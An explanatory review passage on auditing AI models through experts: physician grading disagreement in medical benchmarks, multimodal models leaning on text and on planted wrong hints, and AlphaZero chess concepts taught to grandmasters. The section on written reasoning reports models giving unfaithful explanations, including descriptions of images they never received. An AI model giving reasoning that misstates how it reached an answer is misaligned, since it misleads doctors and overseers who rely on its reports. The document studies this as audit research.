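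Adding the missing facts to the conversation would probably reduce disagreement, but it would also make the test less realistic, since real patients leave things out. It may be better to leave the facts out and add a criterion such as "asks whether the patient is pregnant". Neither change would eliminate the disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No one graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Auditors could measure this with little extra work by mixing a few dozen repeated cases into a later session.

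Training the raters is another option. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians practised on sample conversations for three rounds before scoring 75 others, and the researchers later used disagreements to clarify the criteria. But the practice rounds also compared the clinicians' scores with those of the model graders. Clinicians who learn where they differ from the graders may shift their scores towards the model's, which would make later agreement weaker evidence that the model is right. The study also counts scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreement, and two people choosing whole numbers at random would agree by that standard 52% of the time.

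If physicians still disagree, auditors should report the disagreement. A majority vote hides it, and with two raters there may be no majority. In the fever example, one physician might think two warning signs are enough and another might want more. The reply would score 40% under the first reading and 17% under the second, and auditors should report both scores.

A rater who is alone in calling an action severely harmful may be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction. A unanimity rule is reasonable for a headline figure, but auditors should also have another specialist review every action that any rater called severe.

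### Removing the image or adding a wrong hint

Multimodal models accept images and text together, so an auditor can test which of the two drives an answer by removing one and running the model again. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, ran this test on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with a medical image, a question and five possible answers. The study covered 1,014 cases, including 69 longer case reports. Text largely drove the image diagnoses of all the models tested.

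GPT-4V Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had these results on the 945 quizzes:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and text | 63% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image only | 37% |
| Random guess | 20% |

People who took the same quizzes averaged 49%. The model did better the more text a question contained, while the human respondents did not.

Relying on text can be reasonable, since doctors also read the patient's history. One quiz showed a rash under ultraviolet light. The model correctly answered "erythrasma" from the text alone, because doctors use ultraviolet light to identify this disease. The inference was sound, although the quiz was a poor test of vision.

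The problem is clearer when the text is wrong. Buckley et al. took the 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from an imaginary colleague. Accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the suggested answer 68% of the time. With an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

Some of the drop would probably have occurred without any hint, because the researchers had selected quizzes the model got right and its answers varied from run to run. But chance can't explain why the model chose the suggested answer so often. The invented histories are harder to judge, because a detailed history is evidence and might also change a careful doctor's mind. Giving physicians the same images and hints would show how much of a shift is reasonable.

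Microsoft researchers ran a wider set of tests. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two collections of questions, one from NEJM and one from the medical journal *JAMA*. They also tested 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. These were the results for GPT-5:

| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
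| *JAMA* (1,141 questions) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM (743 questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, image required (175 questions) | 66.3% | 37.7% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy on the last set of questions. To find out where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The clue must therefore have been in the original set of options, though the test can't show whether GPT-5 had memorised those options or could tell which was most likely.

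An older model, GPT-4o, had the lowest score on these questions without the image, only 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer. A doctor would want the model to refuse, so auditors who use this test should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Other results from the study are less convincing. Without the images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly when the order of the options was shuffled, which Gu and colleagues interpret as reliance on the format. But with the images, it answered eight more correctly after shuffling, which they think may be random variation. Random variation could also explain most of the drop without the images.

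In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. They could have checked this by having physicians answer both versions.

### What the benchmarks measure

GPT-5 lost less than four points on the *JAMA* questions without images, so a high score on them is weak evidence of its ability to read an image. Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate what each of several popular benchmarks requires, scoring ten properties from 1 to 3. Five properties concerned reasoning, such as the number of steps and the need to handle uncertainty, and five concerned the image, such as how closely someone has to look at it.

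The clinicians rated the NEJM questions as demanding in both respects. They judged that the *JAMA* questions needed a lot of reasoning but that most could be answered from the text, which fits the small drop when the images were removed. They rated OmniMedVQA, a large collection of questions about medical images, as undemanding in both respects. The clinicians agreed closely, with kappas from 0.67 for the visual detail required to 0.90 for whether the text alone was enough, but these kappas are imprecise because each is based on only a handful of benchmarks. Rating individual questions would give a better estimate and let auditors select the ones that test what they care about.

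*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a finer test than removing the whole image. It covers the part of an X-ray that shows the disease and compares the effect with that of covering an irrelevant part. If the effects are the same, the model may only be reacting to the black patch. The study found that models without access to the images could be about as accurate as those with access, but only models that used the images reached the level of radiologists.

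Auditors can run a similar control on text. For NOHARM, specialists picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Picking these changes required specialists because an engineer may not know which details are harmless. Every model performed worse on the altered cases.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Physicians auditing a model can read this text without special tools because it is already in medical language. It is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

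A physician who reads only a model's explanation might wrongly conclude that the model examined the image carefully. The Decoder describes a study by Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues in which models described visual details even though they had received no image. Gu and colleagues also found correct answers whose explanations cited features that were not in the image.

Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applied this and other tests to three leading commercial models and found systematic unfaithfulness on medical questions. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and deletion improved the answer about as often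 as it made it worse.

The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning matters. If two steps mention the same abnormal blood test, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model needs the information. Deleting steps in groups would reveal this. The test also used only multiple-choice questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing out any reasoning.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for wrong ones. One likely reason is that a model can answer an easy question without using its written steps, so changing those steps doesn't change the answer. The study also found that a model can repeat the same answer while giving different or invented reasons, so asking the same question several times is not an adequate check.

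Physicians should still review the model's reasoning when users will see it, because a false statement in it can mislead a doctor or patient whether or not it influenced the advice. They should grade the advice first, since a fluent argument could make them more lenient.

An auditor should treat a model's stated reasoning as a source of hypotheses about what drives its answers. Suppose a model recommends emergency care for chest pain and gives the patient's age and left arm pain as reasons. The auditor can write one version of the case with a lower age and another without the arm pain, then have the model answer each from scratch. As a control, the auditor can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's hobby. Physicians should decide beforehand, without seeing the model's answers, which changes ought to affect the advice. They also need to check that the altered cases still make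 medical sense, and *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) had two outside clinicians re-annotate its alterations. If the advice stays the same without the arm pain, the auditor should remove both reasons together before concluding that the model ignored them, because either one might have been enough.

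## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

In the medical audits, experts could record only what they already recognised. One way to overcome this limit is to teach experts the model's patterns and then test whether they have learned them. Chess is a good place to try this because engines (chess-playing programs) have outplayed every human for years, so they may use ideas that people lack, and because a strong engine can check whether a move is good.

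AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and picks the most promising move.

### Concepts that people already had

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas in the network. They took concepts that the engine Stockfish computes, such as king safety, and programmed 116 more. For each concept, they trained a probe, a linear model that predicts the concept's value from the network's embedding of a position. The probes could predict many concepts from the trained network but not from an untrained one.

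Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training. Before seeing the other results, he concluded that the program first learned what the pieces are worth and later learned to judge attacks on the king. The researchers' statistical analysis showed the same order.

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main layers, so the later layers were probably computing something else. When McGrath and colleagues split the embeddings into patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns from the later layers.

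### A direction that separates good plans from bad ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts the probes had missed. They treated each concept as a direction in the network's embedding space, as a sparse autoencoder does, but looked for one direction at a time by comparing lines of play.

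The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move. Elo is the standard chess rating scale, and a 75-point lead means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Because both versions were so strong, an idea that distinguishes them is probably one that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the search supplies the line AlphaZero chose and others it rejected. The researchers then look for a direction v that solves this problem:

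**Minimise** ‖v‖₁ **such that** v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ **for every move t**

Here z⁺ₜ is the embedding after move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the embedding at the same point of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most entries to zero. An all-zero v would meet these conditions, so a working program also has to require some minimum difference.

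Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. After the first move, the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line (2, 3, 4). After the second, they give (1, 6, 3) and (4, 4, 2). The direction (0, 1, 0) works because it picks out the middle number, which is higher in the chosen line after both moves. Neither of the other two numbers is higher both times. AlphaZero's embeddings have 16,384 numbers in the layer where the researchers found many of their concepts.

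Some good plans work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves, which rules out more directions that fit by chance.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many candidate concepts still fit only a single position or match something people already know. To remove the first kind, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from each concept. They collected the concept's prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

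A student might improve just because it was learning from a stronger player. As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. However, the students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, so they had learned something from the prototypes besides the concept.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and extracted the main directions of variation from each set of embeddings. They then tried to rebuild the concept's direction from k human directions and from k AlphaZero directions:

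**Novelty** = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

The novelty score measures what people have played, which is not quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate under time pressure, and the filter would count that idea as new.

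### Three phases with four grandmasters

The researchers turned the prototypes into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, each of whom had held some kind of world championship title. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, they were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games for the 2022 study, so at least one participant knew its style well.

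Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that none of the others had. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together.

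An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, but the scores work out to 9. Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

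Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. For any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and total 11 extra puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but far weaker than the reported figures imply.

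### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster moved it to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn in front of the king. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but Black's pawn is now one square further up the board and Black's king is less safe.

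The pawn's position matters a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. After the trade, White has the better position if the pawn is on its new square but is losing if it is on its original square.

A second puzzle on the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

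Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term threats to reach long-term goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. They admit that the link between the two puzzles may not be immediately clear. Their description would fit many good chess plans, so another player can learn little from it.

### Practice effects and the missing control group

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control group. None studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, and none took the second test without studying anything. Some of the rise in their scores could have come from practice with the format. A player who sees a dozen solutions learns that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles, which alone could help with the next dozen.

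The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for unusual moves routinely, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would weaker players. This is plausible, though the grandmaster who improved most had solved none of the first 12 puzzles and so had the most to gain from such a hint.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the second set was much easier overall, but with only four puzzles per concept, luck could easily have affected the results. Because every player had different concepts, the study also can't show whether a concept was easy to learn or its player was quick to learn it.

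A better design would test each grandmaster on concepts they had studied and on others they had not. If scores rose equally on both, the players would have learned a general habit. This design needs no separate control group, which helps because world-class players are scarce, but it still needs more players than the study had. If half of the 22-point rise came from practice, an experiment would need roughly 300 puzzles of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the other half, or 25 grandmasters solving 12 of each.

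### Whether the players understood the concept

Even an improvement limited to the studied concepts would not prove that the players had learned a new idea. The Lichess post argues that people often know an idea and see it in a position but reject it because they miss a critical later move. Provoking a weak pawn is a familiar idea, but the grandmaster may have missed that it makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. Seeing that depends more on calculation than on learning a new concept.

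Matching AlphaZero's move is a more useful measure for an audit, because it shows that the expert has become better at predicting the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether a given concept is present in a new position. The grandmasters never had to do this, since every puzzle contained a concept they had studied, so a player who had learned only to distrust natural moves could have done well on the puzzles.

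To catch this, researchers could mix in positions that closely resemble the prototypes but where the natural move is best. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a similar check on explanations written by language models. Each explanation is a rule that a computer can test on any position. The rule should hold in positions that keep an advantage but not in similar ones where a later mistake has lost the advantage. One rule, that Black has a pawn on a particular square, separated the good positions from the bad ones it was meant to explain. But it also held in the similar positions where the advantage was gone, so it could not have been the reason for the advantage.

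Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, none of them grandmasters, to choose between explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The players preferred those from the new method 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9% includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. The study did not test whether players learned anything from the explanations. The rules describe the positions that an engine's moves lead to, and may not match how the engine evaluates those positions internally.

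Another open question is how far the concepts extend. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues covered only standard chess. It describes a different network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Players who could still apply a concept in Chess960 would have learned more than a pattern tied to familiar set-ups.

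### Fields where no engine can check the answer

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie set a similar standard, calling machine learning "ultra-strong" if the program could teach people what it had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts this standard and says the strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before.

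In medicine, a concept could pass all three tests that Schut and colleagues used and still be a shortcut. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies on surgeons' ink marks. A student network could learn to do the same from examples. If the reference photographs contained no ink, the concept would count as novel. Dermatologists who studied the examples would also get better at predicting the classifier's answers.

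Chess offers some protection against this, because the board shows nearly everything that matters and the rules decide who has won. In a medical version, researchers would have to score the dermatologists against evidence independent of the classifier, such as biopsies from a hospital that does not use ink. For a model that predicts survival, they might have to wait years for that evidence.

The model would also have to be better than the experts at the task, as AlphaZero is. Otherwise an unfamiliar concept is at least as likely to be an error as a discovery. Measuring whether the model is better requires an external test in which it and the experts judge the same cases.

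Two parts of the method would need replacing for a skin-lesion classifier. The classifier doesn't search through alternatives, so there are no chosen and rejected lines to compare. Pairs of counterfactual images, such as benign and malignant versions of one lesion, might serve instead. The novelty filter would need a different record of what experts already know. Grandmasters' games are a fair approximation because they consist of the players' own decisions, but a photograph of a mole doesn't record what the dermatologist noticed, so written reports would be closer.

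Finally, people must be able to learn the concept. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold's predictions are very useful, but according to the paper they have not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study, in chess or in medicine. Outsiders cannot repeat the concept search exactly, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. They could try the search on Leela Chess Zero, which *Chessformer* (2026) describes as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Repeating the teaching would be easier, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles. Another group could give the puzzles to new players and add the control that the original study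 lacked.
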